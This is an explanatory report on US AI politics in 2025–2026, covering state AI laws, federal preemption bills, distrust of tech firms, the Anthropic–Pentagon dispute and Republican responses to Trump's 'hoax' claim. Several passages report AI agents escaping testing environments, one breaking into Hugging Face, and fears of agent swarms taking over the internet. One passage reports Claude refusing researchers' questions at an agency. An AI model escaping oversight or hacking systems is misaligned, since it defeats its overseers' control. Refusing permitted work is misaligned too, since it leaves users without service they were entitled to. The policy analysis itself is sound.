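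On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the federal broadband programme. The Senate had deleted a similar broadband threat. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order does not cancel any law by itself, but a state may still weaken or drop its law to avoid a lawsuit or keep its money.

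Colorado may be an example. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to these changes. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted wherever they conflict with federal regulation.

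### Republican states and Democratic states

States of both parties regulate AI, but they have mostly regulated different things.

| State | Party in control | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democratic | SB 53 | Safety disclosures by developers of the largest models |
| New York | Democratic | RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks from the largest models |
| Illinois | Democratic | SB 315 | Transparency and accountability for the largest models |
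| Texas | Republican | 2025 AI governance act | AI built with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime, among other uses |
| Florida | Republican | 2024 election law | Disclaimers on some political advertisements made with AI |
| Utah | Republican | HB 286, which failed | Safety plans, incident reports and child protection by large developers |

The Texas and Florida laws regulate what people do with AI, and a company could comply with both while training a system it could not control. The California, New York and Illinois laws apply to the developers of the most capable models. This difference may have arisen partly because a Republican legislator in Texas can protect children without asking what an AI system's goals are.

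Utah came close to breaking the pattern. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, wrote HB 286 to cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the Utah Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

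In June, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay, in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. Voters may have had many reasons to prefer him, but opposition from the White House did not stop him from winning. Utah's Republicans were willing to consider a law on the most capable models until their national leaders objected, so the party difference in the table partly reflects pressure from Washington.

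### A federal bill, and the price of passing it

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-chaired the House task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and submit to independent audits every six months. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while still letting them regulate how people use them.

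Many of the moratorium's opponents rejected the trade. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of labour unions, said it opposed any preemption of state authority over AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who supports federal safety rules, judged the draft the best federal framework so far for the most capable models. But his *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) concluded that the draft's preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

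The two sponsors then split up the draft. On 23 July, three Republicans and three Democrats, including the two sponsors, introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act. The new bill would block new state requirements for developers in only three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Some critics of the first draft supported the new bill.

The sponsors dealt directly with loss of control, which the objectors of 2025 had not done. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists a model "evading the control of its developer or user" among the routes to catastrophe. The bill defines catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Companies would have to report any loss of control. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to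 45 days, a power Biden's order had not given any official.

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, had defended the June draft as a way to avoid falling behind China. In July she cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The argument she made in July had been almost absent from the fight over the moratorium. Still, three Republican sponsors are far from a party majority.

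The remaining dispute is over whether the federal rules should be a ceiling or a floor. If federal law required one audit a year and a state wanted two, a ceiling would block the state's second audit, while a floor would allow it. The July bill set a ceiling in its three areas. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published an outline that changed the ceiling to a floor. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

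A floor would satisfy many defenders of state power, but it would not give Obernolte and the industry the single national standard they wanted. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, told a panel in December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not", Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). On the same panel, Fiefia proposed leaving catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and letting states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. This division suits the problem fairly well, since the effects of an AI system that escaped control would not be confined to one state.

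Blackburn might accept something similar, because she never opposed preemption as such. When she abandoned Cruz's deal and brought down the moratorium, she objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed its own protections for children and privacy. In March 2026 she published a draft that would override state laws where they conflict with it and add federal protections for children and artists, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

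To defeat the moratorium, its opponents only had to agree that leaving the states alone was better than a ten-year ban. To pass any federal law, they would also have to decide whether children, jobs or loss of control mattered most, and which government should be in charge. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate and will normally need 60 votes to end debate on a bill. Four Republicans could therefore be enough, as they were in 2025, but this time they would have to agree with the Democrats on what the law should say, and Trump would have to sign it.

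## How far does distrust of technology companies support the case for AI safety?

Steve Bannon and Mike Davis opposed the moratorium as a gift to large technology companies, and a Democrat who agrees with them on little else could share that view. This shared distrust has brought supporters of AI safety many allies. But it is distrust of the companies rather than of the AI systems, and it can also lead people to dismiss the companies' own warnings.

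### Where the distrust came from

Conservatives distrust the companies mostly over speech. In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about emails from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter, and Facebook limited how far the story spread. Many Republicans still believe this helped Biden win. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended Trump's accounts while he was still president. Investors' environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards added to a suspicion on the right that technology and finance elites want to "run the country by proxy", according to Blaze Media's *AI’s PR is in the toilet*.

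Progressives object more to the companies' size and treatment of workers. In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed breaking up Amazon, Google and Facebook. The next year, Democrats on a House subcommittee concluded that those three and Apple held monopoly power, though Congress never passed the main bills that followed. Amazon fought unions in its warehouses, and Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on a California ballot measure that let them avoid treating drivers as employees. At Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Elon Musk sat in front of most of the incoming cabinet.

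These complaints partly conflict, because many progressives had wanted social media companies to remove more false posts, not fewer. A company that reduces one party's distrust can therefore increase the other's. When Meta ended its US fact-checking programme two weeks before the inauguration, it gave conservatives something they had demanded for years, but to many progressives it looked like an attempt to win Trump's favour.

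### What the polls measure

Republicans' and Democrats' views of OpenAI moved apart within two years. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the best-known companies in America by reputation each year. Axios reported that Republicans scored OpenAI 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024, and that the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026. The average gap among the ten highest-rated companies was 2.3 points, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

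Only about 325 people rated each company in each poll, although Harris questioned 16,500 people from 6 to 18 March 2024 (Axios, 2024) and 18,523 from 13 February to 3 March 2026 (Axios, 2026). If roughly 110 of those raters belonged to each party and their scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points (both guesses), the gap between the parties would have a margin of error of about 5 points. A rise in that gap from 1 point to 12 is still too large to be chance. Harris also changed its scoring method in 2026, but this moved company scores by only 0.1 points on average.

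OpenAI ranked 68th in 2026, as it had in Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), even though Republicans and Democrats had moved apart in the meantime. Trump's enthusiasm for AI probably explains some of that divide. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, said that Big Tech had looked left-leaning for a decade and that the AI companies had since "all shifted to the right", except for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

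Anthropic ranked 15th, with a party gap of 1 point. The Washington Times (2026) noted that the company entered the ranking only that year, so nobody can say whether its gap has been stable. With so few raters, the true gap could easily be zero or 5 points. Harris also did most of its interviews before Anthropic's public break with the Pentagon.

Americans trust the leaders of AI companies less than the companies themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in those leaders and 29% had "not so much", a total of 74%. Only 3% had a lot. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reports that the sample was 1,202 people.

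Anthropic's high rank may also depend on whom Harris asked, since it takes ratings of a company only from people who say they are familiar with it. In a May 2026 poll of 1,566 registered voters, conducted by text message and landline, more voters viewed each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI unfavorably than favorably, by 20 to 42 points, according to Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026). Asked which of eight companies they most trusted to develop AI responsibly, 59% chose none or were unsure.

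Much of the distrust of technology companies is directed at people whom voters barely know. In a poll of about 1,800 people for the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026), 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, and 18% had none of Mark Zuckerberg. But 42% thought that events like Trump's September 2025 dinner for technology leaders gave companies undue influence over policy.

People who distrust the companies don't necessarily trust the government to control them. In a 2025 Pew survey that The Washington Times cites, 54% of Republicans but 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well. Although 58% of the voters in the Veleonis survey wanted more federal regulation, 83% distrusted Congress to do it responsibly.

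### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Hawley argued that technology companies should not hold the power they do, which is a claim about people and institutions. He did not make the separate engineering claim that AI systems may escape anyone's control. That claim can be true even if the companies can be trusted with their power, since a well-meaning company that answered to the public could still train a system it was unable to shut down.

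Quinnipiac asked about a similar distinction in its September poll and found that 52% of people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The first group includes people worried about criminals and foreign armies as well as companies. Still, most people who fear AI do not put loss of control first, although the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that most people in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control.

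The two claims support some of the same policies, but not all of them.

| Policy | If companies hold too much power | If systems may escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits and incident reports | Helps the public see what companies do | Helps if auditors test the systems themselves |
| Breaking up the largest companies | Helps | May hurt, because more rivals would be racing |
| Releasing models for anyone to copy | Helps by spreading the power | Hurts, because nobody can recall the copies |
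| Licensing a few closely watched developers | May hurt, by shielding them from competition | Helps if the inspections work |
| Nationalising the leading developers | Moves the power to the government | Helps only if the government is more careful |
| Stopping a local data centre | Gives a town a say over one project | Does little unless many places do the same |

Nationalisation shows the conflict most clearly. If the government owned every leading American developer, it could end the race between them and order a pause without any company losing ground to a rival. But the same engineers would still not know how to align the systems, and the government might race against China instead. Power over AI would also be more concentrated. Democrats who want to take AI away from Altman would now be handing it to Trump, and conservatives who remember officials pressing social media companies about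 Covid have reason to fear a state-owned chatbot.

Local campaigns against data centres are popular but only loosely connected to AI safety. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reported that 65% of the 1,397 adults in a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use. A developer can meet both objections by paying for its own power station and recycling its water, or it can build in another county, and neither step limits what models it trains. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has called for a national moratorium on new data centres. This would stop companies from building in another state instead, but they could still build abroad or train models on the chips they already have.

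The Business Times' *Why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are agreeing on AI* reported that the two men spoke at the same rally in September 2026, the Pro-Human Assembly, which warned that the race towards superintelligence had outpaced anyone's ability to control it. The rally's message was about loss of control, while Sanders and Bannon have both spent most of their careers attacking concentrated power. They can appear together as long as they don't have to choose between breaking up the companies and licensing them.

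### Is the warning a sales pitch?

Roger McNamee, a technology investor who became a critic of Silicon Valley, distrusts the companies so much that he rejects the case for AI safety. He told Woolf that companies that need to raise trillions of dollars have to make their products look revolutionary, and that "this is why they started talking about p-doom", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He describes a large language model as a statistical process applied to historical data, and thinks nothing built that way can threaten humanity's existence unless it puts everyone out of work and causes a bloody revolution.

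He is probably right that some investors hear "this could end civilisation" as "this is very powerful". But the history doesn't fit his account. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were warning about superintelligence years before companies were selling chatbots, and scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell make the same argument without running an AI company. The warnings have also worked badly as advertising to the public. Blaze Media's columnist compares their effect to watching a game of Russian roulette in which the people loading the gun ask for trust. The Los Angeles Times reported that by October 2026 some company leaders were calling for a slowdown. That would be a strange way to attract investors, although a company that is ahead might welcome a slowdown that applied to everyone.

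McNamee's technical point is weaker still. Companies train their models on old text, but they also train them by rewarding success, so the old text puts no obvious limit on what the models can do. McNamee was speaking in 2025, before the escape from a testing environment that Representative Erin Houchin cited. The system that escaped did not threaten human survival, but its escape showed that a "statistical process" can evade the people running it.

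### Who gains from the rules?

Some people also suspect that companies ask for rules to hurt their competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear as part of a strategy of regulatory capture, which means making regulation serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. Vance had hinted at the same suspicion in Paris.

If a rule requiring tests and audits cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety. Regulators may also come to depend on the largest companies for information and staff.

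Marc Andreessen made this argument in a June 2023 essay, using economists' old story about "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted bars to close on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers agreed because they sold illegal liquor while the bars were shut. Andreessen cast sincere safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers. The story is useful because it can apply even when the campaigners mean what they say, as long as someone else profits from what they ask for.

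Legislators can partly address this by exempting small companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic pointed out in reply to Sacks that California's SB 53, which his company supported, exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The hypothetical start-up above would pay nothing. But such an exemption protects newcomers only while they stay small, and it doesn't settle what to do about models that anyone may copy.

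Many large companies have also fought the rules that were supposed to protect them from competition. OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Meta, Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, were among those who pledged money to the industry's new super PACs in 2025, according to Woolf. Those pledges are hard to explain if the donors expected strict safety rules to entrench them. But capture can also produce weak rules. A company that gets Congress to block state laws in exchange for a few reports it would have published anyway has captured its regulator as much as one that gets a licence its rivals can't afford. Sacks has worried mainly about rules that shut out rivals.

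The capture argument is a good reason to examine who writes the rules, who pays the auditors and whether an official can act against a company's wishes. Auditors who depend on the companies for their fees might be lenient with them, as credit rating agencies were with the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis. The commerce secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act to suspend work on a model is harder to explain as a favour to incumbents, since the largest developers would be the most likely to have their work suspended. None of this shows whether AI could escape control, because a company can profit from a true warning.

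### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic attracts all of these suspicions. It asks for regulation while selling one of the leading AI systems. Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX were early investors. Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Sacks and other critics see the company as combining effective altruism with commercial self-interest.

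In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses" under a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused two of them: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday 27 February to back down, and the Pentagon threatened to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, the law on which Biden had based his AI order. Amodei replied that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request" (Chalfant 2026, in *Debatable*). Trump and Hegseth then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

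On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California found one designation invalid and ruled that it was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be designated under this second law without having bad intentions, but the dissenting judge disagreed, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In November the government urged the full court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

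The dispute counts against the simplest version of the capture argument, because Anthropic lost a large contract and its place in the military supply chain over its limits. Anthropic may have taken the stand for publicity, as a critic could argue, but that would have been an expensive and risky way to get it.

Distrust of technology companies does not settle whether Hegseth or Anthropic was right. Hegseth's side can argue that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how the military uses its tools. That is a version of the claim that technology companies should not hold this power. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the government would hold far more power if it could use AI against its own citizens.

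The dispute wasn't mainly about loss of control either. Surveillance is a danger of AI that does what its users want. Autonomous weapons come closer to loss of control, since they remove a person who could intervene. However, the appeals court did expose a difficulty for alignment, because the developer and the user wanted the system to do different things, and the user saw the developer's safeguard as a defect. Part of the evidence against Anthropic was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

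Democrats mostly see the dispute as an abuse of government power. Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, told Chalfant that AI could "turn us into a police state" and called Anthropic's limits common sense. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider. They called the designation politically motivated and warned that companies could not keep any safety commitment the Pentagon disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The signatories had served under presidents of both parties, but the best known, such as Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, had worked for Democrats.

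Republicans were less united. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama thought AI's benefits should outweigh calls to restrict it, while Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Chalfant it was too early to decide. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), on the website Legal Insurrection, presented the ruling as a vindication of Hegseth. The New American, which is further to the right, treated the government as the threat in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. The administration was also divided. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban in September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

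Voters showed the same pattern. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, reports a survey of 1,976 adults in which 73% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said technology companies had a responsibility to set limits on their products. Support fell to 58% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans when the question set those limits against full access for the military, according to an ITIF memo on the poll (2026). Among people who had heard of the dispute, 57% of Democrats called penalising Anthropic government overreach. Republicans were split, with 44% calling it necessary for national security, 39% calling it overreach and 16% unsure.

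The ITIF poll took place on 25 February, two days before Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, so its Republican respondents did not yet have a clear cue from the president. Two weeks after that poll, nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Hegseth, according to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

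## What did Republicans in Congress do when the president called AI risk a hoax?

On September 14, 2026, Trump called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "HOAX" and blamed Democrats for spreading it. More than a dozen Republican members of Congress publicly disagreed with him, but only a few of them pressed for a vote before the November elections. By early December, Congress had not passed a law on the most capable AI models.

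### Where members stood in June

The best record of members' earlier positions is Anusha Mathur's NOTUS database from June. She classified nearly 70% of Republicans as positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats as critical. Under 15% of Republicans were critical, under 15% of Democrats were positive, and she classified the rest as mixed.

Mathur usually coded members as critical if they sponsored the GUARDRAILS Act, which would protect state AI laws. She usually did the same for members who made remarks like those of Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, who said that without new rules the executive branch could trample on Americans' privacy. Members who called for faster permits for AI infrastructure, as the Utah Republican Mike Lee had done, were usually coded as positive. She then emailed every member to check the result. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 more sent statements.

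She could classify fewer than half of the 535 members, and those who talk about AI may hold stronger views than those who don't. Members could also influence their own ratings. About a dozen Democrats got theirs changed to "mixed", and the only Republican office that asked for a change wanted a more positive rating for its member. The corrections therefore made the parties look slightly closer than their public records did.

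A bigger limitation is that Wyden's complaint and Lee's article had nothing to do with loss of control. Mathur would probably have given a positive rating to a Republican who wanted more power stations for data centres but also feared that an AI system might escape.

Some Republicans did have that fear. At a House roundtable in April, Eli Crane of Arizona asked AI executives and academics whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). At the same meeting, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

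### The argument from China

Several Republicans who answered Mathur gave competition with China as a reason to leave the companies alone. Senator Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma complained that some Democrats cared more about climate change than about "winning the AI race". The argument is that the country with the best AI will have the stronger economy and armed forces, and that because China is close behind and will not slow down, rules on American companies would give it the lead. Some Democrats also worry about losing the lead to China.

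Competition with China is a stronger argument against some AI rules than others. A one-year pause could shrink American companies' lead by a year. Reporting an AI escape or publishing a safety plan would take them very little time, so China is a poor reason to oppose either. The argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it builds. If nobody can, there is little point in coming first, as Geoffrey Miller told the National Conservatism Conference.

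A Republican can reply that a Chinese laboratory would take fewer precautions than an American one, so the world is safer if America leads. This is a serious argument, but it holds only if American laboratories do take precautions. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for an AI policy group, used the race with China to argue for action, warning at the April roundtable that the country could lose its lead if Congress neglected the national security risks.

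An international agreement could answer the objection more directly, if each side could check on the other. Efforts to draft one gained momentum in September, before Chinese President Xi Jinping visited the United States. Trump rejected them as "a globalist scheme of control", according to The Irish Times' *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (2026).

### The warnings and the posts

In July, AI agents OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Hindustan Times reported that Congress had passed no law dealing with this, and that California's disclosure law did not apply because the break-in happened during an evaluation designed to provoke bad behaviour.

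In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and said that he and his colleagues believed AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, then published a letter calling for a slowdown. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined his call.

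Trump responded on Sunday 13 September, during a visit to Ireland, by saying that people who wanted to slow down AI were a negative force. The next day he published a series of posts. In one, he said that fears of AI "destroying Humanity" were no different from the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, as Stan reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (2026). In another, he blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" and said he was reminded of "their Global Warming Scam", according to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Donors Turn on Trump Over Key Issue*. The same day, Jensen Huang of Nvidia took a call from Trump on stage at a technology conference, and Trump assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

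Trump's statement was a very clear elite cue. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, describes him as rewriting a complex debate in the language of hoaxes and traitors that his movement had used for a decade. Supporters who had never heard of alignment now knew which side Trump wanted them on. They could tell who was on the other side from the comparison with climate change, which had long divided the parties.

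Trump's claims were less consistent. In the same series of posts, he boasted that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing bad things, which suggests there was something to stop, and that it had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He also asked why any industry's leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. That is a good question, and it fits badly with the theory, popular among his own advisers, that AI companies want regulation to hurt their rivals. David Sacks offered another explanation, telling Fox that Coxon's warning was "a well-orchestrated media op" meant to prepare the public for a government takeover of AI, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Adviser Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot*.

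Democratic leaders made it easier for Trump to treat AI safety as a Democratic cause. Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, who led the party in the House and Senate, called for urgent action. Barack Obama said at a fundraiser that AI would be one of his central issues if he were running for president. Judging by Ma and Miles's experiments, these leaders' support may have made some Republicans more suspicious. But Democrats were also divided. On the day of Trump's posts, Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, an effort to repair the party's ties with the technology industry. Ron Conway, the investor who funded it, had also supported Leading the Future, a super PAC that helped weaken state AI laws.

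### Republicans who backed the president

Speaker Mike Johnson defended Trump, but he had taken his position before Trump's posts. On 13 September he told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. He thought the laboratories should "self-police" and that an emergency session of Congress would mean losing the race to China. The House left that week for a recess that lasted until after the election.

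When reporters asked about the word "hoax", Johnson said Trump was only rejecting the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years, and pointed out that the election was 49 days away, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). This narrower claim is easier to defend, but even if the catastrophe probably won't happen, Johnson can still be wrong to dismiss the risk. One senior Anthropic researcher had put the chance of extinction within a decade at roughly 10%, which means he also expected people to survive.

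On 15 September, Vice President JD Vance said that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop. He was asking them to stop voluntarily, though the Hindustan Times read his remark as a mixed message from the administration. Sacks had likewise told companies frightened by their own unreleased models that he supported their decision to slow down. Vance also compared predictions of disaster to a "Trojan horse" for harmful regulation, according to The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28*. Both men would accept restraint as long as no law required it. Even voluntary restraint might need the government's help, since competitors who agreed to pause together could be prosecuted under antitrust law.

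The Defense Department went further than either of them, posting a graphic that promised "Americanism, not effective altruism" and so reviving the old label for the AI safety cause.

Other Republicans in Congress dismissed the warnings as a money grab. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes them as trusting the technology but distrusting the largest companies that make it. That distrust had helped defeat the moratorium on state laws a year earlier, and it now gave some Republicans a reason to ignore what the companies said about their own products.

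### Republicans who disagreed

The news channel MS NOW found more than a dozen Republican lawmakers who said they took the risks of AI seriously. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Thom Tillis of North Carolina said, "It's not a hoax." Representatives Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, who usually side with Trump, also disagreed with him.

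John Kennedy of Louisiana came closest to the alignment argument. He worried that AI systems could become something like "an independent species" that did not share human values and would "no longer work for us". Josh Hawley had left that concern out of his National Conservatism speech a year earlier.

Many of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress said nothing, and reporters can only quote those willing to talk. The group of dissenters is also about the size of the group Mathur had already rated critical in June, which had at most 17 members, so some of them may have been sceptics already and now had an occasion to speak. The senators MS NOW quoted probably also found it easier to speak because none of them faced voters that November. Tillis was retiring, and the others had years left in their terms.

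Ted Cruz is better evidence that some minds changed. In 2025 he led the fight for a ten-year block on state AI laws. After the September warnings, which he called "scary as hell", he told CNN that "we need substantially more regulation when it comes to AI". The American Conservative suspects that he wants to stand apart from Vance in the 2028 presidential race. If so, he must think that many Republican primary voters disagree with Trump about AI.

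A senator can say that a risk is real without supporting a law to address it. On 16 September Kennedy tried to pass a bill on the Senate floor that would have required AI companies to have a way of shutting down a rogue system. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, which was enough to block the bill under the procedure Kennedy was using. Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in a day. He had also opposed the federal ban on state laws, and both positions are consistent with a distrust of federal power. Kennedy had already told Fox News Digital that there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything", according to *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) on RedState, a conservative site that sided against Kennedy.

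Republicans outside Congress complained too, mostly about the election. One donor told Politico that AI might not kill everyone but "might kill vulnerable Republicans this year". Another thought that voters cared little about AI beyond data centres and that the price of diesel was hurting the party more. Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, warned candidates in a leaked memo that "unqualified support" for more data centres was a losing position. A candidate could take Fabrizio's advice in full and still agree with Trump that loss of control was a hoax. (How voters themselves responded is a separate matter.)

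The activists made a broader case. At the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, where Coxon was also due to speak, Steve Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both attacked the unchecked power of technology "oligarchs" and called for urgent legislation to slow AI down. The same week Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, told a protest in a heavily Republican county of West Virginia, "I'm not a sheep, I don't just blindly follow." Kremer and Bannon have no vote in Congress, but Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence eight days after the assembly.

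### What the safety bills would require

Republicans who wanted to act could choose from several proposals. The details below come mainly from the Hindustan Times and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | What had happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Make developers submit models to the government for testing | The sponsors asked for a vote in September |
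| Senate draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Impose a duty of care, let the government seek to block a release, and override state AI laws | Talks had stalled by 29 September |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require outside audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model | It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November |
| Kill-switch bills | Lieu (D) and Moran (R) in the House, Kennedy (R) in the Senate | Require a working way to shut a system down | Paul blocked Kennedy's bill |
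| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence for good and pause advanced development | It was still in committee in November |

In the July break-in, OpenAI's agents escaped before anyone had decided to release them, so a power to block a model's release would have come too late. The commerce secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act would also cover development and internal use. That is early enough, but an official would still have to learn of the danger in time.

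A kill switch is the most direct response to loss of control, and Republicans seem comfortable with it. Kennedy insisted that his bill would not put the government in charge. The House version would go a little further by letting the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. But a switch works only if somebody notices the problem, and only on computers the company controls, so it might not stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere.

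Hawley and Blumenthal's plan would let the government examine each model itself. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that swarms of agents hacking public websites had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. Hawley also sponsored a bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, that would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators. Lawsuits come after the damage, but a company that expects to pay for an agent's escape has more reason to prevent it. By early October, Hawley's "populist push" was exposing a split in the party, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which relayed a Politico report.

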